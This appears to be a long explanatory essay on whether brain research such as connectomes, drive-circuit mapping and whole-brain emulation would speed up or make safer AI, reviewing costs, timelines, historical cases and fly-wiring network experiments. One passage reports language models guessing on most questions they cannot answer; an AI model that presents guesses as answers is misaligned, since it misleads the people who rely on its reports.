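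Marblestone told Patel that he would like a map of just the drive circuits in humans, alongside complete maps of the brains of mice and other mammals. The cost looks manageable. The human hypothalamus is about four cubic centimetres, eight times the volume of a whole mouse brain. At the $30 million per mouse brain that IFP expects, mapping it would cost about $240 million, not including the much larger brainstem.

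But a map that stopped at the edge of the hypothalamus would cut off many of the fibres connecting it to the rest of the brain. Byrnes's theory is largely about how learned ideas come to trigger inborn drives, and the predictors that connect the two belong to the learning circuits. So a map of the drive circuits alone would show what the inborn part does but leave out much of how it becomes linked to ideas like "friend".

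The five-brain proposal avoids that problem by mapping everything, so it would finish mapping a whole mouse brain, including the cortex, a year before labelling the reward circuits. Byrnes could accept this because he thinks maps of the cortex reveal little about learning. Someone who agrees with Marblestone about what these maps reveal has more reason to worry.

Restricting the map wouldn't restrict the equipment either. Microscopes and tracing software that work on the hypothalamus also work on the cortex, and outside users could bring their own tissue to the facility from the fifth year. A funder can choose which data to pay for and which to analyse first, but has much less control over what other people map with the same methods.

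### Other ways neuroscience might help

Drive circuits are only one of the options in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a long survey whose authors include Marblestone and Payne. It assesses seven routes and sorts them by what they might improve: robustness (sensible behaviour in unfamiliar situations), specification (getting a system to do what people meant) or assurance (being able to check that it does). Some routes aim instead to simulate a human mind along with whatever makes it safe.

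| Route | Hoped-for benefit |
|---|---|
| Copy how the senses represent the world | Robustness |
| Train models of brain and body on recordings and behaviour | Simulation |
| Build biologically detailed brain models | Simulation |
| Scale up models of human reasoning from cognitive science | Simulation, assurance |
| Fine-tune AI systems on brain data | Specification, robustness |
| Infer the brain's own training goals and rewards | Specification |
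| Use neuroscience methods to look inside AI systems | Assurance |

Mineault and colleagues say they prefer routes that improve safety without drastically increasing capability. The last row looks best by that standard, because tools for inspecting an AI system need not make it more capable. The first row is harder to judge, since a vision system that copes with unfamiliar scenes is both safer and more useful. They also admit that people are an odd model for safe AI, since we fight wars, hold prejudices and are easily manipulated. They propose copying selected traits, such as cooperation, and leaving out the rest. That requires knowing which circuits produce which traits, so copying a brain without that knowledge would not be enough.

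Several of these routes have progressed since 2024. The network that predicts activity in the mouse visual cortex is an example of the first, although predicting a mouse's neurons is still some way from making an AI system more robust. The five-brain proposal came from the search for the brain's rewards. Two of the survey's authors later co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which covers the biologically detailed route, the one with the longest timetable.

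### When emulation might arrive

Byrnes has another reason to want human connectomes. If they were already stored when someone worked out the brain's algorithms, whole brain emulation might arrive soon after brain-like AGI, or even at almost the same time. People could then perhaps use emulated humans to manage the transition. Whether this is realistic depends on timing and cost.

The cost of mapping brains has fallen sharply. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first roundworm connectome and roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), by Max Schons, who also co-wrote that report, cites a 2023 estimate for the mouse from the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a tracing program that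 reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 80 gives roughly $90–260 million, which is why people now discuss a mouse connectome as an ordinary large project.

They still disagree about how soon it will come. MIT's McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect a map of the mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years.

| Goal | Cost | Time | Source |
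|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse connectome | about $30 million per brain | two years from the start of funding | IFP |
| Mouse connectome | $100 million | about five years | Schons |
| Mouse connectome | not given | 10 to 15 years | McGovern Institute |
| Mouse emulation | about $1 billion | 2030s | Schons |
| Human emulation | tens of billions of dollars | late 2040s | Schons |

Schons calls his emulation dates optimistic, and they depend on someone first emulating a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's. He says costs could easily be ten times higher, and that emulating a mouse brain could take ten years longer and a human brain 20 to 50 years longer. His simple extrapolation from mouse costs gives about $100 billion for the first human wiring map alone, so the estimate of tens of billions for a whole emulation must rely on methods continuing to get cheaper. He also expects the first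 emulations to combine data from many brains, so they wouldn't be copies of any particular individual.

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* separates the work into two problems. One is scanning, which means finding out how a particular brain is connected. Twenty electron microscopes would need about four years to scan a mouse brain, or 80 machine-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so scanning one would take roughly 190,000 machine-years and cost on the order of $100 billion. Combining expansion microscopy with faster optics might reduce that to 16,000 machine-years and $4 billion, but nobody has yet combined them at the necessary resolution. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion, cites a more hopeful estimate of about a year for a human brain, using X-rays from a particle accelerator. The memo's author replies that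 people have demonstrated this method only on tiny specks of tissue, at a speed that would take millions of years for a whole brain.

The second problem is to find the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over time. Researchers understand fairly well how neurons respond over milliseconds, but not how they change over hours and days, because nobody can photograph the same synapse in full detail before and after learning. The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and then examining their molecules. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough. Schons points out that even the roundworm is difficult, since the best recordings cover about half of its 300 neurons, and only while researchers hold it still.

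### Whether emulations would make the transition safer

Running an emulation would be expensive as well. The memo estimates that one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. At $2 an hour each, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. The emulation could run at up to five times human speed, so an hour of its work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a skilled person. The nearest existing attempt, a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in Shanghai, ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at 1/120 of real speed. Its designers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot show individual cells.

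The memo's author has other objections to emulation as a safety measure besides its price. The author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, well before Schons's date for a human emulation. Even with AGI to help, producing an emulation would take at least six months and more likely over a year. The emulation might also be a poor copy. Small changes in brain chemistry, from drugs or lack of sleep, alter how people learn and feel, so an emulation built on slightly wrong rules could be in effect drunk or insane. Improving its intelligence would be riskier still. The author thinks developers would know more about what was happening inside an AI system they had designed and tested than inside an emulation.

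The memo's estimate of the benefit is tiny and depends on several guesses. It gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and a 10% chance that governments could then sustain a moratorium on AI. In that 1% of cases, it assumes that having emulations in time would cut existential risk by ten percentage points, and that $100 million would make this 0.3% more likely. If both 10% guesses were 30%, the benefit would be nine times larger. Against that benefit, the memo estimates that the same $100 million would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. Anthropic's Claude helped write the memo and drafted most of the appendices, where the one-day figure appears, so these numbers are useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter.

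One hope is that researchers could study brain emulations as working examples of human values. The author thinks this is probably unnecessary, because language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and researchers can interview people. A distinction in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests a reply. A language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, because it has learned what the person wrote and not the process that produced the writing. If alignment depends on how people come to care about each other, a model of what they say about caring may be a poor substitute for an emulation.

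That is a reason to study the mechanism, but doing so doesn't require a whole emulation. The memo acknowledges that neuroscience could reveal useful things about reward circuits long before anyone completes an emulation, so most of the objections to emulation don't apply to Byrnes's proposal. Schons took up emulation mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, but now doubts that motive because AI is moving so fast.

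Drive maps could also come too late to help. If the five-brain programme started in 2027, it would label its first reward circuits in 2029 and finish in 2031, and researchers would still have to work out what the circuits do. Marblestone told Patel that connectomes would probably make little difference if transformative AI arrived around 2027. He guessed it was closer to ten years away, which would leave time to use the maps, but only after what he called "a really big push" costing hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars.

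## The dispute over whether brain research has advanced AI at all

Some people fear that brain research will hasten dangerous AI, and some hope it will make AI safer. Both groups assume that AI developers can use what neuroscientists find, but researchers disagree about whether those findings have ever helped developers much.

Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, argue that AI's major leaps came from neuroscience. They drew on a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025 for about seventy researchers and programme managers from neuroscience, AI, robotics and related fields. In their account, each leap began with a specific finding about the brain that engineers then turned into an algorithm, and they want governments and universities to invest in more work of this kind. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence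 from studying the brain?*, had already reviewed much of the same history and concluded nearly the opposite, that the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely and ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

Inventors who were thinking about brains when they found a method may have been close to finding it anyway. People worried about spillover need to know how much later AI would have reached the same point without the neuroscience. Nobody can measure that delay directly, but the details of each case give some idea of it.

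Both sides agree that the artificial neural network owes something to the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic gate, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt turned that model into a machine that could learn. The neural network is probably the most valuable thing AI has taken from the brain, yet it required only a crude knowledge of neurons. Backpropagation, the standard training method, wasn't a discovery about the brain. But *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) credits a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists with first seeing its importance for AI. (Hassabis co-founded the AI company DeepMind.) If this is right, AI gained more in that case from people who had studied the mind than from any particular finding.

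### Convolutional networks

The best example in support of Zador and colleagues is the convolutional network, which made computers good at recognising images. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Each of the cells they called simple cells responded to light in one small patch of the visual field, its receptive field. Typically, light in one part of the patch excited the cell and light in an adjacent part inhibited it. They later described complex cells, which seemed to pool the signals of several simple cells.

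In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a program called the neocognitron, which alternated layers of filtering and pooling. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation in 1989 and used it to read handwritten digits. After 2012, with faster computers and more data, such networks came to dominate computer vision.

A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and applies the same weights at every position. Suppose a layer has 10,000 units and each takes input from a patch of five by five pixels. The layer would need 250,000 weights if every unit had its own, but with one shared filter it needs only 25. The network can then learn from far fewer examples, and what it learns about an edge in one corner applies everywhere else in the image.

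Sharing weights means assuming that all the receptive fields in a layer are shifted copies of one another. Gershman found that the 1959 paper contradicts this. Some cells had a long, narrow centre with wide flanks, while others had a large centre with slits beside it. A few had just two regions side by side. The receptive fields ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, and in 1974 Hubel and Wiesel reported that the fields get larger away from the centre of vision. So weight sharing, which made these networks practical, was an engineering idea that contradicted the biology.

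The idea of stacking small local filters and pooling their outputs came from research on the visual cortex, but engineers might well have reached it anyway. By the 1960s they were already sliding small filters over pictures to find edges, and it is obvious that a cat looks much the same on the left of a photograph as on the right. Hubel and Wiesel plausibly saved AI several years, but it is hard to argue for much more. It also took 21 years for their work to lead to a first program, and 30 for a practical one.

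### Temporal-difference learning

In reinforcement learning, a program has to judge how promising a situation is before any reward arrives. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out a way to do this in the 1980s, called temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each step, the program corrects its last prediction using its next one:

*V*(now) ← *V*(now) + *α* × [*r* + *γ* × *V*(next) − *V*(now)]

Here *V* is the future reward the program predicts, *r* is the reward it has just received, and *α* sets how fast it learns. The discount *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is the prediction error.

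Suppose a dog has learned that a bell means food, so *V*(bell) is 1. A light now comes on before the bell. If *α* is 0.1 and *γ* is 1, the error when the bell rings is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and *V*(light) rises from 0 to 0.1 although no food has arrived. Psychologists had long known that animals learn this way and called it second-order conditioning. Hassabis and colleagues say such experiments were closely connected to the development of TD learning.

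Wolfram Schultz and other neuroscientists later found that dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave much like the term in brackets. They fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward fails to come. Zador and colleagues include this among the leaps that AI owes to neuroscience, but in the same sentence they concede that Sutton and Barto had formalised the signal "independently". Sutton published the method in 1988, years before the main papers linking it to dopamine appeared in the mid-1990s.

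Gershman doubts that even the animal experiments contributed much. Sutton and Barto published one model of conditioning in 1981 and another in 1990, based on largely the same experiments, but only the later one used TD learning. If the data had strongly suggested the rule, they could have found it in 1981. The difference by 1990 was that they understood the engineering problem better. The rule also had precedents within AI, such as a draughts program Arthur Samuel wrote in the 1950s, which adjusted its estimate of a position towards its estimates of later positions.

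Hassabis and colleagues reach a different verdict partly because they count psychology as neuroscience. The distinction matters in a debate about brain maps and implants because the experiments behind TD learning, which used bells and food, required no knowledge of the brain's wiring. TD learning is therefore little evidence of what such knowledge would do for AI.

Neuroscience might have helped AI by encouraging engineers to persist with methods that weren't working well yet. Hassabis and colleagues point out that engineers have a reason to keep trying such a method if the brain turns out to use it. Gershman accepts a version of this, which he calls convergence. The dopamine findings could have encouraged DeepMind to persist with reinforcement learning. Such encouragement would speed up AI without supplying any new idea, and a historian would find it very hard to detect.

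### Attention and memory

The claim about attention is weaker. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, turns each word into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores each word's query against the keys of the other words, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to average the values. The result for the word "it", for example, can then include information from the noun it refers to. Zador and colleagues trace this mechanism to a principle of the cortex, that a brain with limited resources has to devote them to whatever is relevant.

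But a standard transformer doesn't save resources in this way. It compares every word with every other, so a passage of 1,000 words takes about a million comparisons. Hassabis and colleagues describe some networks that were closer to biology. They took "glimpses" of one part of an image at a time, as the eye does, which limited the computation needed for large images.

The attention in language models owes more to machine translation than to neuroscience. Earlier translation programs encoded a whole sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers, which lost much of the information in long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues let the program refer back to individual words instead. Researchers had good reason to try this even if they knew nothing about the cortex, so attention would probably have arrived at about the same time without neuroscience.

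DeepMind's researchers know experience replay first-hand because they used it in DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. DQN stored what it had seen, what it had done and what happened next, then trained on random samples of these records. It sampled at random because neighbouring game frames are so alike that training on them in order works badly. Hassabis and colleagues say that a theory of memory "directly inspired" the method. According to the theory, the hippocampus records events quickly and replays them later, often during sleep, to train the neocortex, which learns more slowly.

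The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin published experience replay in 1992, three years before the paper that set out the theory, though the DeepMind team may well have had the theory in mind. Hassabis and colleagues explain that the theory was itself a response to a problem with artificial neural networks, which tend to forget old tasks when they learn new ones. So an idea that DeepMind took from neuroscience had come partly from work on artificial networks.

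Elastic weight consolidation, a DeepMind method from 2017, fits Zador and colleagues' description better because it turned a specific brain finding into an algorithm. Microscope studies had shown that some synapses enlarge when an animal learns a task and then resist further change. The method imitates this by identifying the weights that mattered most for an old task and making them harder to alter. It didn't solve the problem of forgetting, though, which Zador and colleagues still list among AI's main weaknesses in 2026.

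These cases support Gershman's view that the inspiration was loose. His claim about which way ideas moved between the fields is harder to check. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (Fontaine, 2025) found AI terms in 26,374 of 855,691 neuroscience papers from 1970 to 2020, or about 3%. That shows ideas and tools moving from AI into neuroscience, but the study didn't measure movement from neuroscience into AI.

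### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Researchers can test which parts of a brain-inspired program make it work, even though they can't rerun the history of AI without Hubel and Wiesel. Several teams have done this with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). The founders of Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore company, developed HRM as undergraduates in a brain laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to Fortune (2025).

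Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, say that three features of the brain inspired the design: areas arranged in a hierarchy, different speeds at different levels, and feedback connections. The program has a fast module for detailed work and a slow one for planning. Each keeps an internal state, *L* for the fast module and *H* for the slow one:

- At every step, *L* ← *f*(*L*, *H*, puzzle)
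- Once every *T* steps, *H* ← *g*(*H*, *L*)

They compare this with the brain's slow theta waves and fast gamma waves, though they concede in a footnote that the modules don't correspond to particular brain rhythms. They also train the program with a shortcut that sends the error signal back through only the last update of each module, which they consider more biologically plausible than tracing it through every step. The two modules run inside an outer loop, which restarts the program from its latest internal state up to 16 times to try to improve its answer.

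HRM has 27 million parameters (adjustable weights), thousands of times fewer than a large language model. It still scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5%.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then investigated. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, confirms that the program was impressive for its size, scoring 32% on hidden puzzles, but attributes little of this to the hierarchy. When the team replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about five percentage points of the original, even though the transformer was untuned and used less computation. The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing one round of refinement during training added 13 points, and using eight loops instead of one doubled the score.

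ARC Prize also found that HRM had learned less about puzzles in general than its score suggested. Its training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not the answers it had to produce. When the team trained it on those examples alone, it still scored 31%. HRM also had to learn a separate label for every version of every puzzle. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* that these labels add about 449 million parameters to the advertised 27 million.

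In October 2025 Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, dropped HRM's brain-inspired design in *Less is More* (2025), replacing its two modules with a single small network that alternates between improving its working notes and updating its answer. This Tiny Recursive Model has about a quarter as many parameters as HRM, not counting the puzzle labels, and scored higher on every test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the design won first prize for papers in the 2025 competition.

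On a set of very hard sudokus, the new model solved 56.5% with the biologically plausible training shortcut and 87.4% when the error signal passed back through a full cycle of steps. Using two separate networks, as HRM does, also lowered the score, to 82.4%.

Two later studies went further. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues retrained the main models in the same set-up and found that separate fast and slow modules gave no consistent benefit and that keeping training stable mattered more (*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, 2026). Glass, Zhang and Swoboda reduced the program to one internal state and one repeated update (*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, 2026). The table gives Jolicoeur-Martineau's figures for the first two models and each later team's figures for its own.

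| Model | Parameters, without puzzle labels | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 (harder) | Hard sudokus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, June 2025 | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% | 55.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, October 2025 | 5–7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% | 87.4% |
| Stabilised model, September 2026 | 13.6 million | 59.5% | 11.7% | 98.4% |
| Single-state model, November 2026 | 5–7 million | 50.0% | 8.3% | 91.2% |

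The teams used different amounts of training, so this isn't a strict ranking. But removing the explicit hierarchy clearly did no lasting harm.

One of the original ideas has survived in a weaker form, since mixing fast and slow changes does seem to help. In the single-state model, some parts of the state change completely at each step while others change slowly. When Glass and colleagues made every part change at the same rate, accuracy on the sudokus fell by nine points. Shakhvalieva and colleagues also kept a fast state and a slow one, though a single network updates both. Glass and colleagues think the mixture helps by preventing the program from memorising its training puzzles, and they cite earlier engineering work that used the same technique.

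A defender of brain inspiration could fairly argue that the Tiny Recursive Model would not exist without HRM, since a brain analogy can speed up AI by leading someone to a design that works for other reasons. But ARC Prize notes that an earlier design, the Universal Transformer, already had a similar outer loop. The brain facts behind HRM were also well known among neuroscientists, so nobody needed a new brain map or recording to think of it.

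### Progress without new neuroscience

The doubters can also point to the rest of AI, where companies have made enormous progress since the transformer was introduced in 2017 by training such networks on more data with more computing power. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. No recent discovery about the brain obviously contributed to this progress. Companies keep many of their methods secret, so some influence may be hidden. But Zador and colleagues had good reason to list recent examples of major leaps, and the latest one they list is attention.

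They reply that present methods will leave AI with three gaps: it can't interact with the physical world, learns poorly from experience, and wastes energy and data. They think scaling up current systems is unlikely to close these gaps.

The first gap has narrowed enough that "cannot interact" is no longer accurate. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a proof of concept. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026), general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid, and the best succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The gap remains because Zador and colleagues set a harder test, making an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, which is far less predictable than a production line.

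The second gap combines two problems. One is that AI systems fail to detect when they lack an answer, though this now varies greatly between models. In tests by Artificial Analysis in October and November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4%. At least one developer has therefore found a way to make a model decline to answer when it is uncertain.

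The other problem is that a model generally stops learning when its training ends. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a longer report from the same workshop, contrasts this with the brain, which learns over seconds, hours and years. Developers work around the limitation by giving models long working memories and documents to consult. Zador and colleagues are right that this doesn't change what the model itself knows. Continued learning is their strongest example of what AI still lacks, although agents that can keep notes now do a great deal of useful work without it.

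The third gap is still very large. Zador and colleagues estimate that training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours, while a brain runs on 20 watts. A brain therefore uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours in its first 30 years, and one training run uses as much energy as roughly 9,500 brains do in that time. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company can copy a trained model, unlike a person, for millions of users. People also learn language from far less text than language models do.

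Sapient Intelligence is trying to narrow the data gap. In May 2026 it released a language model based on HRM, which it claims needed up to 1,000 times less training text than leading rivals (Sapient Intelligence, 2026). Given what others found when they examined the original HRM, it would be unwise to credit the brain-inspired design before someone has compared the new model with an ordinary network trained on the same text.

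With plentiful money and chips, companies have built very capable AI despite its inefficiency. An efficient method derived from the brain would matter more during a ban on AI development, for the reason the critic of emulation research gave. So a spillover could matter in the areas where AI developers still have most to learn from the brain.

### Whether neuroscience was too young

Both enthusiasts and worriers reply that AI may have taken little from neuroscience because neuroscientists didn't yet know much. Hubel and Wiesel recorded from one cell at a time. Zador and colleagues point out that researchers can now record from tens of thousands of neurons at once, switch chosen types of cell on and off, and consult a complete wiring diagram of a fly's brain. They argue that neuroscientists have only recently gained the tools to extract engineering principles from the brain instead of loose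 analogies. The critic of emulation research gives the same explanation for the poor record.

The reply is reasonable, but people have made it before. In July 2017 Hassabis and colleagues wrote that new tools promised a revolution in understanding the brain and that ideas from neuroscience would become "increasingly indispensable" to AI. They named efficient learning, planning and an intuitive grasp of the physical world as areas where it would help. AI has since improved greatly at planning, mostly through transformers and more computing power. Nine years isn't long in neuroscience, but AI has come a long way in that time without the promised help.

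Gershman's deeper objection is that better data won't reveal the brain's principles unless researchers know what kind of pattern they are looking for. Many of the best ideas in neurobiology came from other fields. Engineers and mathematicians, for example, developed information theory before anyone used it to explain how neurons encode signals. On this view, a wiring diagram is most useful to people who already have a theory to test.

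That objection may be weakening, because AI research has now produced many theories to test. Marblestone hopes a connectome would help settle whether the cortex uses something like backpropagation, which fits Gershman's account quite well. The connectome might only confirm what engineers already do. Or it might show that the brain relies on a method they tried years ago and abandoned, and that finding could be very valuable to an AI company.

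Engineers have repeatedly taken a rough outline from the brain and discarded the details, which suggests that finer maps of the same structures may add little. The history is least informative about the discovery that worries people most, the rule by which the cortex learns. Neuroscientists have never been able to tell engineers what that rule is, so no past case shows what AI developers would do with it, or whether it would work better on their computers than their existing methods.

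## Do measured wiring diagrams make better AI?

We can test for spillover more directly with a connectome than with the history of ideas. A programmer can copy the wiring into an artificial network and see whether that network learns better than one connected differently. Several teams have done this with the fruit fly maps. Biologists made those maps mainly to understand flies, so each attempt is a small case of spillover.

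### From wiring diagram to network

Each neuron in the map becomes a unit that holds a number, its activity. The program updates all the units again and again with a rule like this:

new activity = *f*(outside input + sum of weight × activity over all the neurons that connect to this one)

Here *f* is a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Suppose a neuron receives ten synapses from an excitatory neuron with activity 0.5 and four from an inhibitory neuron with activity 0.25. If synapse counts serve as weights, its total is 10 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 4.

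Programmers feed the data into some of the neurons, often sensory ones. After a few updates, the program reads its answer from other neurons, such as those that carry commands to the muscles. A fly neuron can't take in a photograph or a chess position, so programmers add an input layer that translates the data into neural activity and an output layer that translates activity into an answer. They usually train both layers.

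Some teams keep the synapse counts from the wiring diagram as fixed weights. Others use the diagram as a mask, which determines which neurons may connect, and let training set the strength of each connection. A mask discards the synapse counts but lets the network adapt to tasks that flies have never faced. The main experiments all use standard AI training methods, so they test the fly's wiring but not its learning rules.

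### Why researchers rewire the map

A network built from a fly brain might do well simply because it is large, or because a few of its neurons have a great many partners. To rule this out, researchers compare it with a rewired control, which they make by swapping the ends of connections. With four neurons and two connections, one swap looks like this:

| Network | Connections |
|---|---|
| Fly's wiring | A → B and C → D |
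| Rewired control | A → D and C → B |

A and C still send one connection each, and B and D still receive one each. After millions of swaps, the control has the same number of connections as the fly and the same highly connected neurons, but almost none of the original pairs. If the fly's wiring still does better, the advantage must come from which neurons connect to which.

A swap can also change more than the researcher intended. If A detects a smell and D drives a muscle, the control has a direct route from smell to movement that the fly lacks.

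### Images and chess on a larva's brain

In *Biological Processing Units*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) built a neural network from the wiring diagram of a fruit fly larva's brain, which has about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. They set the weight of each connection by its synapse count, kept those weights fixed, and trained only the layers around the brain network. The resulting system recognised 98% of handwritten digits and 58% of small colour photographs in ten categories. An ordinary network with the same number of trained weights and a random, untrained middle section scored 97% and 52%.

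Yu and colleagues also tested chess puzzles, counting one as solved only if every move was right. A version with 232,912 trained weights solved 59% after training on 10,000 games and 63% after a million. A larger version with about two million weights beat a transformer of the same size. When they added a conventional search program that looked six moves deep, it solved 91.7% and beat a transformer with nine million weights.

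Much of this is hard to credit to the larva's brain. In the chess programs, a trained network of a standard type processed the board before the fly neurons received any input, and the search program would help almost any chess player. Yu and colleagues didn't test a rewired version of the brain for comparison, but two of their other results suggest that the exact wiring matters little. Accuracy on the photographs kept rising as they enlarged the brain up to fivefold with invented neurons, connected at random to match the larva's overall wiring statistics. When they fed in small sets of training images through only one of the larva's senses, the neurons for breathing worked better than those for sight.

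### Walking and flying

In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the adult fly's wiring for a task closer to its natural one, controlling a simulated fly body. The connection weights in their program, FlyGM, are fixed at the synapse counts, with inhibitory synapses counted as negative, but each neuron also has trainable settings for properties the map doesn't show, such as how excitable it is. The team first trained FlyGM to imitate an ordinary neural network that could already control the body, then improved it by trial and error. FlyGM learned to make the body walk, turn and fly.

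FlyGM was also faster than the comparison networks at learning to imitate. The table shows the simulated fly's heading error, in degrees, after all the training.

| Controller | Slow straight walk | Hardest turn |
|---|---|---|
| Fly's wiring with synapse counts | 4.96 | 8.29 |
| Fly's wiring, all connections equally strong | 4.91 | 11.00 |
| Rewired control, all connections equally strong | 7.84 | 13.55 |
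| Ordinary network | 6.76 | 13.90 |
| Random connections | 12.11 | 125.36 |

The headline comparison, 8.29 against 13.55, is a little unfair because only the fly's wiring used synapse counts. With equal connection strengths in both networks, the gap on the hardest turn shrinks by about half, to 2.55 degrees. The fly's pattern of connections still has a clear advantage, and on the straight walk the synapse counts made no difference. This is good evidence that fly wiring suits a fly's body. However, FlyGM needs more time per step and more memory than an ordinary network.

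### Addition and a small language

The most surprising result comes from *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026), from KAIST, a South Korean university. Cho, Kang and Kim built a network of 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, using the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord to determine which neurons were connected. They started every connection at a random strength, then trained them all.

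One task was to add two whole numbers with a sum of at most 100. On sums held back from training, the fly's wiring averaged 92.77% accuracy and the rewired controls 67.93%. The lowest of the four runs with the fly's wiring scored 78.79%, still above the best rewired run at 72.47%.

In the other task, the network received signals through the fly's leg neurons, such as strong pressure on one leg and then weak movement of another. It had to match two scenes that differed only in the order of events to the right English descriptions, which used a vocabulary of 100 words. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The fly's wiring averaged 61.59% accuracy and the rewired controls averaged 44.17%. In a separate comparison with 20 rewired networks, the fly's wiring scored 71.35% and the best of the 20 scored 58.85%.

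Flies don't need to add, so this is the best evidence that a connectome contains something of general use. But the rewired controls differed from the fly in more than which partners each neuron had. About 30% of the fly's connections are matched by one running the other way, compared with only 0.5% after rewiring. Rewiring also cut the average shortest route between the leg neurons and the output from 2.55 steps to 1.38.

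The shorter routes might explain part of the gap on the language task, where the network has to remember two events before describing them. They are less likely to explain the gap on addition, because the team placed that task's inputs and outputs at random across the nervous system. Two-way connections could explain both gaps, since they let activity circulate. If they do, an engineer could get the benefit by using the same proportion of two-way connections, without copying the rest of the map. Cho and colleagues propose testing controls that preserve such features.

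They also tried a network in which every unit connects to every other, with about as many trained weights. It scored only 8.72% on the language task, worse than guessing, so it had barely learned the task. It had about 5,000 units, compared with the fly's 166,700, which makes it a poor stand-in for the networks that AI companies use.

### Borrowing circuit designs

AI developers are more likely to borrow features of a brain's design than to copy a whole brain. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues at Columbia University, 2026) describes a network built this way, called FlyVision. It copies general features of the fly's visual system rather than the measured connections. These features include separate channels for spots brighter and darker than their surroundings, and loops that process the same information several times.

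On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, FlyVision's first answer was right 66.53% of the time, against 69.25% for ResNet18, a small network that engineers designed about a decade ago. FlyVision has about a third as many weights as ResNet18 but needs roughly four times as much computation per image. It was slightly better than ResNet18 on chest X-rays (92.76% against 91.56%) and slightly worse on skin diseases. On the small photographs where the larva's brain scored 58%, ResNet18 scored 83% and FlyVision 78%.

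FlyVision is therefore a respectable compact network, but it gives an AI company little reason to switch. Li and colleagues haven't yet removed its fly-inspired features one at a time, so nobody knows whether those features explain its performance. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model also looked like a success for brain-inspired design, until other teams removed its parts and their results suggested that the brain-inspired ones contributed little.

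### How an apparent advantage can vanish

In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) compared the fly's wiring with random wiring in a model of the fly's visual system that learns which way an edge is moving. The fly's wiring at first seemed much better, but both networks had started from weights already trained on the fly's wiring. Dhiman then started both networks from the same untrained weights, and finally replaced the random network with a rewired control.

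| Starting weights | Comparison network | Its extra error after five training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Already trained on the fly's wiring | Random | 0.184 |
| Same untrained start | Random | −0.002 |
| Same untrained start | Rewired | 0.0003 |

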